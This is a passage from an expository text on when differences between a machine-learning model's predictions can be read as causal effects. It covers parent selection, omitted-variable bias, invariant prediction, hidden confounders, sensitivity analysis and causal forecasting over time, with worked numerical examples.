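5. For each parent Xᵢ, change its value while keeping the other parents at the person's own values z, and take the difference between the predictions. A feature coded 0 or 1 changes to its opposite. A continuous one increases by a chosen amount δ, which gives f(xᵢ + δ, z) − f(xᵢ, z).
6. Rank the features by these differences and report the top few.

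Step 5 is a plug-in estimate, the same calculation that produces two points on an ICE curve. MODE adds a claim about when this calculation has a causal meaning, and the claim applies whether f is a linear regression or a neural network. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the estimates were about as accurate as those from dedicated causal estimators that were also given only the parents.

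### What the ranking leaves out

Let X₁ = 2·X₂ + noise again, but now let

Y = X₂ + 3·X₁ + noise.

A model that has learned this equation gives X₁ an effect of 3 and X₂ an effect of 1, so MODE ranks X₁ first. But raising X₂ by one unit also raises X₁ by 2, so the outcome rises by 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. If the two changes are equally easy to make, raising X₂ is the better choice.

The two numbers in the ranking also measure different things. X₂ is a confounder for X₁, so the 3 is both the direct and the total effect of X₁, while the 1 is only the direct effect of X₂. A user who doesn't know the direction of the arrow between the features cannot tell which number is also a total effect.

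The error is worse for an indirect cause. If a third feature X₃ raises X₂ one for one and has no other route to Y, its total effect is also 7, but its direct effect is zero, so MODE deletes it at step 2. In the heart attack example, suppose that diet acts only through blood pressure and cholesterol, and that the data contain all three. Diet will then be missing from the list. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know which habit to change, since people can usually change their habits more easily than the bodily states through which the habits act. Estimating total effects requires knowing the arrows among the features, and the method was designed to avoid needing them.

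### Why effects of the outcome spoil the estimate

Suppose that X is the only cause of Y, and that the data also include Z, a noisy measurement of Y:

Y = βX + e, Z = Y + w.

Let e and w be independent, normally distributed noise terms with mean zero and equal variance. A model that has only X learns βX, and β is the causal effect. A model that also has Z can do better, because Z − βX = e + w contains information about e. Since the two terms vary equally, the best prediction attributes half of their sum to e, so the model learns

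βX + ½(Z − βX) = ½βX + ½Z.

The coefficient of X is now half its causal effect, and Z has a coefficient of ½ even though changing Z would not affect Y.

Adding Z also halves the mean squared error, so anyone who selects features by predictive accuracy will keep it, and testing on held-out data will confirm the choice. More data will not bring the coefficient of X to β, because ½β is the correct value for prediction. Among cases with the same Z, the average outcome rises by only ½β for each unit of X. If w varied less than e, the coefficient of X would be smaller still, and it would be zero in the limit where Z is a perfect copy of the outcome.

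Using descendants of Y as predictors causes a second problem, which Li and colleagues treat in their Lemma 4. The price of wine is a collider because quality and the market both affect it. A model that predicts quality from price therefore comes to depend on the market, even if nobody recorded the market. A model that uses only the causes of quality avoids this dependence.

### Features that are neither causes nor effects

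A feature that is neither a direct cause nor a descendant of Y does no harm in the population if all the direct causes are present. This follows from the Markov condition. For any such feature N,

E[Y | parents, N] = E[Y | parents],

so the best possible model ignores N. In principle, then, the search for parents is optional. An analyst who is confident that the features include every direct cause and no effect of the outcome can give the model all of them and read off the same controlled direct effects.

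In a finite sample, the extra features can make the estimated effects less accurate. Suppose N is an indirect cause whose correlation with the parent it acts through is 0.99. In a linear regression with these two features, including N multiplies the variance of the parent's estimated coefficient by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Methods that penalise large coefficients may avoid that variance by splitting the parent's effect between the two features, so that each appears to have about half the parent's true effect. Deleting the non-parents avoids both problems, provided the search has not deleted a parent by mistake.

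### Combinations that never occur

Li and colleagues do not list positivity among their assumptions, but their consistent-model assumption presupposes it, because the model has to match the population's probability of Y given the parents. If a combination of parent values never occurs, the population has no such probability for the model to match. Step 5 of MODE still requires a prediction whenever changing one feature produces that combination.

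In the equations above, suppose the noise in X₁ shrinks until X₁ is always exactly twice X₂. The formulas X₂ + 3·X₁, 7·X₂ and 3.5·X₁ then give identical predictions for every case that can arise, so no amount of data will show that the direct effects are 1 and 3. The data include both direct causes and no descendant of the outcome, yet a plug-in estimate for X₂ could be 1, 7 or 0, depending on which formula the algorithm returns. The independence tests also fail, because X₁ does not vary once X₂ is known.

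Having many parents creates a milder version of the problem. Twenty parents coded 0 or 1 have more than a million possible combinations, and most data sets will contain only a small fraction of them. The model has to estimate the outcome for the rest from similar cases, and the causal assumptions don't determine which cases are similar in the relevant way.

### Training in one market and predicting in another

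Li and colleagues argue that a parents-only model's predictions also hold up better when circumstances change. They tested this with simulated data based on the wine example. Each of three binary features adds 10 points to quality, and noise with variance 1 accounts for the rest. The price equals 1 plus 0.8 times the quality, plus its own noise, and every price is 2 higher in the second market than in the first. They trained each model in one market and measured its error in both. The table shows the results for models trained in the first market.

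| Model | All features, same market | All features, other market | Parents only, same market | Parents only, other market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.61 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 3.96 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The figures for linear regression follow from the equations. The best linear prediction in the first market gives the price a weight of 0.8/(0.8² + 1) = 0.49. This reduces the mean squared error from 1, the variance of the noise in quality, to 1/1.64 = 0.61. In the second market all prices are 2 higher, so every prediction is about 0.98 too high. The square of that, about 0.95, is added to the mean squared error, for a total of 1.56. The forest did much worse, presumably because it relied more on the price.

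The same weight on price distorts the causal estimates. With price in the regression, each of the three causes has a coefficient of 10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.49) = 6.1, although its true effect is 10. This error also occurs in the first market, where the model that includes price predicts most accurately.

Whether the parents-only model predicts better than the model with all features depends on how much prices differ between the two markets. If prices had been 1 higher in the second market instead of 2, the error with all features would have been about 0.85, below the parents-only error of 1. The two errors are equal when the price difference is about 1.3.

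Li and colleagues also trained models to distinguish cancerous from normal lung tissue using the activity of 90 genes. They trained the models on samples from patients at Harvard and tested them on data from Michigan and Stanford. A search on the Harvard data returned three genes as parents. A random forest's error rate rose from 2% on held-out Harvard samples to 12% on the Stanford samples when it used all 90 genes, and from 3% to 7% when it used only those three.

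This is weaker evidence than the simulation. Each Stanford test set had only about 14 samples, so the gap between 12% and 7% is less than one sample per test. It is also doubtful that the three genes are parents. Tumours change the activity of many genes, so the data probably contain descendants of the outcome, and the search cannot distinguish them from causes. With only about 110 training samples, the model with 3 features may have done better simply because it fit less noise than the model with 90.

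### Invariance across environments

The parents-only model kept its accuracy because interventions on variables other than Y replace those variables' equations and leave the equation for Y, including its noise term, unchanged. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves for linear systems that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under any such intervention.

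The paper also uses this fact to find causes. The method requires data from several environments, such as different experiments or places, and has three steps.

1. For every subset of the features, test whether a single regression on that subset fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report only the features that belong to every one of them.

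If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of true parents passes at least 95% of the time. When that set passes, every feature the method reports is a true parent. The method therefore reports a false cause at most 5% of the time, however many subsets it tests.

Peters and colleagues do not need faithfulness for this guarantee, and the features may include effects of the outcome. A subset containing an effect may pass, but the final result will not include that effect if the parents alone also pass. Like Li and colleagues' approach, the basic method does not allow for hidden confounders of the outcome.

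However, the method may identify no causes. With only one environment, even the empty subset passes because there is no other environment to compare it with, so no feature is common to all the passing subsets. The two wine markets would give the same result. The market affects only prices, so quality has the same distribution in both, and the empty subset passes. Finding the causes of quality would require places where those causes differ, such as regions with different soils. The tests in Lemma 3 can find parents in a single environment, but only because they assume that the data contain no effects of the outcome.

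A set of features can also be invariant even if some of them are not causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom presents differently in populations with different skin tones. If the other symptom does not, a model that uses it along with both causes is just as stable as a model that uses only the causes, and it predicts better. Its coefficients for the causes would still be wrong as estimates of their effects, for the same reason that Z halved β.

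Tests on real data suggest that stable effects of the outcome are common. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared feature sets on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and other areas. Each data set covered several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train a model in some and test it in another. They chose the causal features based on published research. In all 16 tasks, models with every available feature were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, both in the original domains and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in the new domain. Accuracy there improved when features affected by the outcome were added to the causal ones.

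One task was to predict who has diabetes, with domains defined by race. High blood pressure and heart disease are among the effects of diabetes, and they help predict it in any group if the disease causes them in every group. The causal set contained only 4 of the 25 features: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Nastl and Hardt placed weight, diet and exercise in a broader set of "arguably causal" features, because diabetes may also change them. The broader set predicted diabetes better than the causal set but worse than all 25 features.

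Nastl and Hardt stress that these results do not refute the theorems. The theorems concern the complete list of direct causes, and a list of four features almost certainly omits some direct causes of diabetes. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) adds that the relationship between some of the causal features and the outcome changed across domains, which should not happen if the assumptions hold. It attributes the larger models' success to non-causal features whose relationship with the outcome was stable. Nastl and Hardt's study therefore shows that analysts can seldom assemble a complete set of direct causes, even with the help of the research literature.

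According to Kostin and colleagues, methods that look for invariant predictors often do worse than ordinary training on realistic benchmarks, and causal knowledge is most useful when environments differ greatly. The wine simulation fits this pattern, and its break-even point is a price difference of 1.3. A model may stay accurate in a new place because it relies on causes or because it relies on stable symptoms, so its accuracy there is poor evidence that its responses to changed inputs are causal effects.

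### Advice for a German borrower

The last experiment in the paper shows how MODE might be used to advise a person. Li and colleagues used a well-known set of 1,000 German loans, in which the outcome is whether the borrower kept to the contract. For illustration, they assumed without argument that the data contain every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects. They converted the data to 61 binary variables, from which PC-Select returned seven parents, and trained a random forest of 500 trees. For one borrower, the forest gave a 95% probability of bad credit. MODE listed three changes, each of which would supposedly reverse that prediction.

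| Suggested change | Predicted probability of good credit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | |
| Have more than 100 marks in savings | 98% | 0.93 |
| Own a house | 93% | 0.88 |
| Have other credits | 90% | 0.85 |

Moving a hundred marks into a savings account seems very unlikely to turn an almost certain defaulter into an almost certain payer. More plausibly, savings reflect income and self-discipline, which also affect repayment and which the data do not record directly. If so, the assumption that the model has every direct cause fails. The data also cover only loans that the bank granted. People with little in savings who still got a loan may have had other strengths that the bank could see but the data do not record.

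The figures are uncertain even as predictions. Seven parents, each coded 0 or 1, have 128 possible combinations, which leaves an average of fewer than eight borrowers for each combination. MODE then ranks the estimates and reports the largest, and in a small sample the largest estimates tend to be inflated by chance.

The data also violate the requirement of an unbiased sample. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same data, bad loans were deliberately and heavily oversampled. If a bad loan was six times as likely as a good one to enter the sample, a predicted 95% chance of bad credit would correspond to about 76% among the bank's actual borrowers, and a predicted 2% to about 0.3%. That alone would shrink the effect of the savings account from 0.93 to 0.76.

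The first suggestion may contain a more basic mistake. The first category of savings in the codebook of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) is less than 100 marks. Li and colleagues call their variable "Savings.account.1" and interpret the value 1 as more than 100 marks. Their names for the housing and credit history variables follow the codebook's order. If their name for the savings variable does too, a value of 1 means less than 100 marks, and the change with the largest estimated effect was to have less in savings.

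The third suggestion is also hard to interpret, because the codebook labels that category "critical account/ other credits existing", which sounds like a reason to refuse a loan. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that the coding information in the older version contains severe errors, so this label may be wrong.

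## What happens when a direct cause is missing from the data

The hardest of Li and colleagues' assumptions to defend is that the features include every direct cause of the outcome. Few data sets come close to meeting it. A missing cause may do no harm, or it may give an estimated effect the wrong sign, depending mainly on whether it is associated with the treatment.

### College and wages

In scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects*, the developers of a popular machine learning library simulate the hourly wages of 10,000 people. Each wage is

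wage = 2·college + 5·ability + 0.2·experience + 1·parent's wage + noise,

where college is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for everyone else. A person has a degree if

9·ability + 0.02·parent's wage + noise > 0.7.

Ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. Ability raises both college attendance and pay, so it is a confounder. A linear regression with all four features recovers the true coefficients. The last column of the table, calculated from the equations, gives the values the coefficients approach with unlimited data if the regression leaves out ability.

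| Feature | True coefficient | Coefficient with ability | Coefficient without ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.97 |
| Ability | 5.0 | 5.0 | |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Parent's wage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |

When the model leaves out ability, the estimated effect of college is almost 50% too large, but the predictions are nearly as accurate. The share of the variation in wages that the model explains on test data falls from 97.5% to 96.8%, so someone who saw only this model would not suspect a problem from its accuracy.

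The error follows a formula that economists have long used, which *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) restates:

coefficient without the hidden variable − coefficient with it = γ × δ.

Here γ is the coefficient of the hidden variable in the full regression, and δ is the average difference in the hidden variable between cases whose treatment differs by one unit but whose other features are the same. Their product is the omitted-variable bias. In the simulation, γ is 5, and graduates' ability is on average about 0.195 higher than that of non-graduates whose parents earn the same, so the bias is 5 × 0.195, or about 0.97. The calculation for the first coupon shop, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, used the same formula.

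The bias is zero if either factor is zero. Experience is unrelated to ability in this simulation, so its coefficient stays at 0.2.

### Searching for direct causes when some are hidden

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model's response to a changed input shows that the input is a direct cause. Its model intervention effect (MIE) is the plug-in estimate for one case when a binary feature changes from 0 to 1. The average model intervention effect (AMIE) is the mean MIE over all cases in a data set, which equals the height of the partial dependence curve at 1 minus its height at 0.

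Cheng and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes no hidden variables, faithfulness, a model that reproduces P(Y | X) exactly, and features that include no descendant of the outcome. Under these assumptions, a feature has a non-zero AMIE if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. As in Li and colleagues' work, the user needs no causal graph of the features. Judging whether each of m features comes before the outcome takes m judgements, while a full causal ordering would take about m²/2. In Cheng and colleagues' example, biologists know that gene activity affects how much protein a cell makes, but often do not know which genes affect which others.

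One half of the theorem is slightly too strong, because differences can cancel when averaged. Suppose the first shop's coupon raised loyal customers' chance of buying from 50% to 70%, but annoyed the others, lowering theirs from 50% to 30%. Half the customers are loyal, so the AMIE is zero, even though the coupon is a direct cause. Faithfulness does not rule this out, because loyal customers receive most of the coupons, so coupon holders still buy more often than other customers (62% against 50%). The proof correctly shows that the prediction changes for some cases, but then assumes that the average changes too. The separate MIEs, or ICE curves, would reveal the coupon's effect.

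For data with hidden variables, Cheng and colleagues divide hidden direct causes into three kinds, according to their neighbours in the graph.

| Hidden direct cause U | Graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| With a recorded parent X, its activator | X → U → Y | diet → cholesterol → heart attack |
| With a recorded child X, its proxy | X ← U → Y | test score ← ability → wage |
| With neither, a standalone cause | U → Y | a lucky meeting → wage |

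Theorem 2 assumes that there are no standalone hidden causes and keeps the other assumptions. Under these assumptions, every recorded direct cause, activator and proxy has a non-zero AMIE. Cheng and colleagues consider activators and proxies acceptable substitutes for the hidden causes.

For activators this is reasonable. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the data contain. In the heart attack example, diet disappeared from the ranking because the data included the bodily states through which it acted. If the data omit those states, diet becomes a direct cause among the recorded variables, and changing it does change the outcome.

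### A proxy's number is not an effect

A proxy for the missing cause can get a nonzero coefficient even if it has no causal effect. Suppose the regression in the wage simulation includes a test score instead of ability, and the score equals ability plus random error with the same standard deviation as ability. The score then gets a coefficient of about 1.9. Giving someone the answers before the test would raise their score without changing their wage, so the score's causal effect on the wage is zero. Under Theorem 2, the score still counts as a correct discovery.

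Including the test score lowers the college coefficient from 2.97 to about 2.6, closer to the true value of 2, but most of the bias remains because the test measures ability imperfectly. Real tests add another problem because, according to scikit-learn, IQ tests partly measure education. If a degree raised the score by 0.15, the college coefficient would fall by another 0.28, to about 2.3. This estimate would be closer to the truth only by luck, since the coefficient would fall below 2 if a degree raised the score by more than about 0.32.

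College is both a direct cause of wages and a proxy for ability. If it had no effect on wages, the model without ability would still give it a coefficient of 0.97, and that would still count as a success under the theorem. Cheng and colleagues want their measure to help experts decide whether to trust a model, and for that purpose it may be enough to know that a feature stands for something that matters. But a school leaver deciding whether to go to college needs to know how much college itself affects wages.

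### False discoveries

A feature can also have a non-zero AMIE when it is neither a cause nor a substitute for one. By Theorem 3, this happens in three cases:

1. The feature is a parent of a proxy.
2. The feature shares a hidden ancestor with a proxy.
3. An "inducing path" connects the feature to the outcome.

Coaching for the test is an example of the first case (coaching → score ← ability → wage). The score is a collider, and the model holds it fixed. Among people with the same score, those who had coaching tend to have less ability. If coaching raises scores by 0.1, the model will predict a wage about 0.19 lower for a coached person than for an uncoached person with the same score, although coaching has no effect on wages.

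Theorem 4 offers a remedy for the first two cases. Coaching and wages are independent unless the analyst holds the score fixed, so the analyst can test each feature for independence from the outcome and discard those that are independent. This fails if richer parents pay for more coaching and their children also earn more for other reasons, because coaching will then be associated with wages and the analyst will keep it. The theorem should therefore include the condition that no other open path connects the feature to the outcome.

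On an inducing path, every recorded variable between the feature and the outcome is a collider and also a cause of the outcome. (A relaxed version drops the second requirement for the variable next to the outcome.) The wage simulation contains such a path:

parent's wage → college ← ability → wage,

with college also affecting the wage. Suppose parents' wages affected their children's pay only by making college more likely. Their total effect would be about +0.009 for each unit of the parent's wage. The regression without ability would give them a coefficient of about −0.004, since among graduates, those with richer parents needed slightly less ability to get in. An independence test would not remove this false discovery, because parents' wages really do affect the outcome.

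### Tests on random graphs

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorems on random graphs of 40, 60 or 80 recorded variables, with two, four or six arrows per variable. They generated 10,000 cases from each graph, trained a logistic regression and a random forest, and compared the features with non-zero AMIEs to the true direct causes. In some tests, they also hid two, four or six variables.

| What is hidden | Average share of direct causes recovered |
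|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% to 100% |
| Variables chosen at random, none a standalone cause | 84% to 99% |
| Standalone direct causes (four arrows per variable) | 69% to 86% |

In the second row, activators and proxies count as direct causes. The printed definition of the score cannot be right. It divides the size of the union of the true and discovered causes by the number of true causes. That union includes every true cause, so the score could never be below 100%. Cheng and colleagues must have meant the intersection, which makes the score the share of true causes that the method found.

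False discoveries don't lower this share, so a method that declared every feature a cause would score 100%. The tests therefore provide no evidence for Theorem 1's claim that other features have an AMIE of zero. The lower scores in the second row must mean that the models missed some true causes, although Cheng and colleagues attribute them to false discoveries from inducing paths. In a separate count, inducing paths were uncommon, with 2 to 10 cases in each set of 100 graphs with four hidden variables.

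The low count is partly due to how the experiment hid variables. In a graph of 60 variables with four arrows each, a variable has about eight neighbours on average, so hiding four variables at random would hide an average of only about half a direct cause of the outcome. Real data sets tend to lack the causes that are hard to measure, such as ability or motivation, and these often affect many of the recorded features. In the last row of the table, every hidden variable was a direct cause, so comparing that row with the one above can't separate the effect of the kind of hidden cause from the effect of the number hidden.

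An experiment on car insurance shows that an accurate model can give a wrong list of causes even when the data include every direct cause. Cheng and colleagues used a published network in which the only direct causes of the cost of a claim for a car are damage to the car, its value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost with 98.6% accuracy. The six highest AMIEs in the logistic regression all belonged to columns for damage or theft. In the forest, severe accidents ranked fourth and the cost of damage to other cars ranked sixth, although neither is a direct cause. The car's value, which is a direct cause, was not in either model's top ten. Theorem 1 requires a model that reproduces P(Y | X) exactly, and an accurate model can still differ from P(Y | X) enough to change the ranking.

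### When a hidden cause is only noise

Cheng and colleagues say that standalone hidden causes make a causal interpretation "impossible", because the model then lacks part of the mechanism. They are right if the aim is to list every direct cause, but a model that lacks these causes can still be used to estimate the effects of the features that the data do contain.

Let X be all the recorded features, and let U be a hidden direct cause that is independent of them. Suppose that X and U together include every direct cause of Y, and that X includes no descendant of Y. What a perfect predictive model learns is

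P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | x).

If someone sets all the features to x, the outcome has the distribution

P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u).

The term P(y | x, u) is the same in both lines by Lemma 1, because x and u include all the parents of Y. Only the weights can differ, as they did between the conditional mean and the adjustment formula. But U is independent of X, so P(u | x) = P(u), and

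P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)).

The hidden cause has the same distribution whatever values the features take, so it acts as noise. The same is true of several hidden causes, provided they are jointly independent of the features.

For example, a shop might send coupons to a random half of its customers without knowing who has just been paid. Suppose a coupon raises the chance of buying from 20% to 30% for customers who are waiting for their pay, and from 50% to 80% for those who have just received it. If half the customers are in each group, a model without payday data predicts a 35% chance of buying without a coupon and 55% with one. The difference of 20 points is the correct average of the two groups' effects, 10 and 30 points. But the shop can't tell from this model that the effect is three times as large just after payday.

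Randomised experiments depend on the same fact. No clinical trial records every direct cause of recovery, yet comparing the two groups gives the average effect because random assignment makes the treatment independent of the unrecorded causes. Li and colleagues' own proof also allows for background factors U that affect only the outcome, which are standalone hidden causes. If such causes ruled out a causal interpretation, Theorem 1 could apply only to outcomes that the recorded features determine completely.

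Estimating effects therefore doesn't require every direct cause to be in the data. It is enough for each hidden direct cause to be independent of the features. For the effect of a single treatment, the hidden cause need only be independent of that treatment among cases with the same values of the other features, as long as none of those features is a descendant of the treatment. In the wage simulation, experience met this weaker condition, but college did not.

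A missing cause may still be correlated with the recorded causes even if it has no recorded parent or child except the outcome. Suppose the neighbourhood where people grow up affects both whether they go to college and whom they know, and their contacts help them find better-paid work. If the data include neither neighbourhood nor contacts, contacts have no recorded parent or child except pay. But graduates still have better contacts on average, so the estimated effect of college on pay will be too high.

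Recovery fell to 69% even when the hidden causes were standalone because the derivation assumes unlimited data, while the experiments used 10,000 cases per graph. Each hidden cause adds noise to the outcome, which makes weak effects harder to distinguish from zero. The models' accuracy also fell, from around 80% with two hidden causes to around 65% with six. More data would reduce this estimation problem but would not remove the bias in the wage simulation, which is a failure of identification.

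Cheng and colleagues advise against using AMIE to explain an inaccurate model. But accuracy is a misleading test of whether effects are correct when a direct cause is missing. The wage model without ability explains 96.8% of the variation, yet it overstates the effect of college by half. A model of a randomised trial may predict individual outcomes poorly and still give the right average effect.

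Independence keeps a missing cause from distorting differences between averages or probabilities, including the AMIE, but not every measure of an effect. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example with a randomised treatment and one other cause, which half the patients have. The treatment multiplies the odds of the outcome by 5 both in patients who have that cause and in those who don't.

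| | Untreated | Treated | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without the other cause | 50.0% | 83.3% | 33.3 points | 5 |
| Patients with the other cause | 90.9% | 98.0% | 7.1 points | 5 |
| All patients | 70.5% | 90.7% | 20.2 points | 4.1 |

The overall difference of 20.2 points is the average of the differences in the two groups. The overall odds ratio is 4.1, even though it is 5 in each group and nothing confounds the treatment. Statisticians call the difference collapsible and the odds ratio non-collapsible. *Built-in Selection Bias in Proportional Hazards Models with Omitted Covariates* (2026) shows that the hazard ratio, a common measure in survival studies, is non-collapsible too.

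The coefficients of a logistic regression are log odds ratios, which can change when an analyst adds a feature that is not a confounder. This property is called non-collapsibility, and the change may look like confounding. According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), non-collapsibility pulls an estimate towards zero but never past it, whereas confounding can easily reverse the sign. Comparing predicted probabilities avoids the problem.

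### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Analysts often cannot rule out an unmeasured cause of the outcome that is associated with the treatment. They cannot estimate the resulting bias from the data, but in a sensitivity analysis they calculate the bias that a confounder of a given strength would produce and judge whether such a confounder is plausible.

Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, describe a version for linear regression that rewrites the omitted-variable formula in terms of explained variation:

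|bias| = √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × σ_Y / σ_D.

- R²_D is the share of the variation in the treatment, after accounting for the recorded features, that the hidden variable explains.
- R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome, after accounting for the treatment and the recorded features, that the hidden variable explains.
- σ_Y and σ_D are the standard deviations of what the regression leaves unexplained in the outcome and in the treatment. The data supply both.

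Their example uses a survey of 1,276 refugees from Darfur, in Sudan, who were in their villages when government forces or allied militias attacked. The question is whether being injured made people more or less willing to make peace. In a regression that adjusts for village, gender and several other features, injured people score 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace. The causal interpretation assumes that within a village the violence hit people of the same gender more or less at random. This assumption would fail if, for example, bombs were more likely to hit the centre of a village and people living there held different views.

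To set a plausible limit, Cinelli and colleagues compare the hidden confounder with gender, which strongly predicts attitudes and was one of the few things the attackers could target. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 0.9% of the remaining variation in who was injured and at most 12.5% of the remaining variation in attitudes. The ratio σ_Y / σ_D is about 0.65, so the largest bias is

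√(0.125 × 0.009 / 0.991) × 0.65 ≈ 0.022.

In the worst case, the estimate falls from 0.097 to 0.075. It falls to 0.053 if the confounder is twice as strong as gender, and to 0.030 if it is three times as strong.

The result depends heavily on which recorded feature the hidden one is compared with. A confounder only a tenth as strong as village would reduce the estimate to 0.020, and one a fifth as strong would reverse its sign, to −0.068. Cinelli and colleagues consider a confounder that strong implausible, because the attackers singled out some villages but had little means of singling out people within them. This argument relies on knowledge of the war, which no calculation can replace. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) lists the use of such knowledge in sensitivity analysis among the field's open problems. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that several earlier methods can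 lead to wrong conclusions about how robust a result is when the recorded features used for comparison are correlated with the hidden one.

The robustness value summarises the analysis in a single number. It is the share of both the treatment and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes it as recommended for routine reporting alongside regression results. In the Darfur study the robustness value is 13.9%, but a confounder that explained 7.6% of both would be enough to make the estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero.

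An estimate can have a high robustness value and still be inaccurate. In the wage simulation, the estimate made without ability would have a robustness value of about 69%. Ability explains only about 40% of the remaining variation in college attendance and 25% of that in wages, which is too little to produce the whole estimate, but omitting it still produced a third of the estimate.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula from linear regression to flexible machine learning models. Its version includes a third factor, the correlation between the errors that the hidden variable causes in the outcome model and those it causes in the treatment model. The bound sets this factor, which lies between −1 and 1, to 1 unless the analyst has a reason to choose less, so the true bias may be much smaller than the bound. For example, suppose the hidden variable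 U is normally distributed with mean zero, the treatment is D = U², and the outcome is Y = θD + U. U completely determines the treatment and accounts for everything else in the outcome, yet a regression of Y on D gives the correct θ because U and U² are uncorrelated.

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to American 401(k) plans, which let employees save for retirement before tax. People whose employers offered a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people whose employers did not. After using random forests to adjust for income, age, education and other features, the researchers estimated that being offered a plan raised assets by about $9,000, assuming the same effect for everyone, and by about $8,000 without that assumption. But firms that offer plans may differ in ways the survey did not record, such as how much they add to their employees' savings. The robustness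 values, which allowed for sampling error, were 5.4% and 4.5%, so the data could no longer rule out an effect of zero if these unrecorded differences explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets.

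## Forecasts over time: when the difference between two predictions is causal

Most of the data sets discussed so far record many customers, workers or towns once each. A central bank deciding whether to raise interest rates observes a single economy month after month. Its forecasting model can predict inflation with the rate at 4% and at 5%. *When are time series predictions causal?* (Carlson and Shephard, 2026) gives conditions under which the difference between two such forecasts is the effect of the change in the rate.

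Forecasting needs its own conditions partly because we observe only one history. We cannot compare this March with a version of the same March in which the central bank left its interest rate unchanged, so we have to compare it with other months. Those months differ in ways that matter, because the bank sets the rate in response to the state of the economy. Past inflation affects both the rate and future inflation, so it is a confounder. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) therefore describes time itself as a potential confounder. Effects also take time to appear. A rate rise may lower inflation a year later, and by then the bank will have set the rate several more times, partly in response to the effects of the first rise.

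### The potential system

Carlson and Shephard's potential system framework divides the data for each period t into features Xₜ, a treatment Aₜ and an outcome Yₜ, in that order. Let Hₜ be everything recorded before period t. The system has four parts.

1. A treatment rule, Aₜ = αₜ(Hₜ, Xₜ, Vₜ), in which the treatment depends on the past, the current features and some noise Vₜ.
2. Potential values, which are the features and outcomes that would occur under each possible sequence of treatments. They cannot depend on later treatments, and a period's features cannot depend on that period's treatment.
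3. Branches. On the branch for a, the past stays as it was, someone sets the treatment at time t to a, and later treatments follow the rule again, responding to whatever has changed.
4. Consistency. If the treatment at time t really was a, the data record what happens on the branch for a.

Write Yₜ₊ₕ(a) for the outcome h periods later on that branch. The dynamic causal effect at horizon h is

Yₜ₊ₕ(a) − Yₜ₊ₕ(a′).

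This is a total effect, because later treatments respond to the first one. Carlson and Shephard also define a direct effect, which keeps later treatments at the values they actually had. Both effects concern a single departure from the treatment rule, with the rule unchanged. A central bank that adopts a new rule is making a different intervention, and the public may change its behavior in response.

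Only one branch happens, so the aim is to find an average of these effects. The average can cover all possible histories and features, or only cases with the same features Xₜ, the same past Hₜ, or both. Economists call the average over all histories and features an impulse response function. Rambachan and Shephard (2021), in *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?*, had already given conditions under which it is causal.

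### Four assumptions and a theorem

Each assumption below restricts how treatments arise and applies to every treatment value a and horizon h. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "among cases with the same".

1. Branch-randomisation: Aₜ ⊥ Yₜ₊ₕ(a). The treatment is unrelated to what would happen under any treatment, as if the bank drew its rate from a hat.
2. Branch-unconfoundedness: Aₜ ⊥ Yₜ₊ₕ(a) | Xₜ. The same is true among periods with the same current features.
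3. Branch-sequential randomisation: Aₜ ⊥ Yₜ₊ₕ(a) | Hₜ. The bank may respond to the recorded past, but otherwise its choice is as good as random.
4. Branch-sequential unconfoundedness: Aₜ ⊥ Yₜ₊ₕ(a) | Xₜ, Hₜ. The bank may respond to both the past and the current features.

Theorem 2 turns each assumption into a statement about forecasts. Under the fourth,

E[Yₜ₊ₕ(a) − Yₜ₊ₕ(a′) | Xₜ, Hₜ] = E[Yₜ₊ₕ | Aₜ = a, Xₜ, Hₜ] − E[Yₜ₊ₕ | Aₜ = a′, Xₜ, Hₜ].

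The left side is an average causal effect, and the right side is the difference between two predictions. The other three versions drop Hₜ, Xₜ or both from each side, depending on the assumption. Under branch-randomisation, for example, the difference between two forecasts that use only the treatment equals the average effect.

The proof takes two steps for each prediction:

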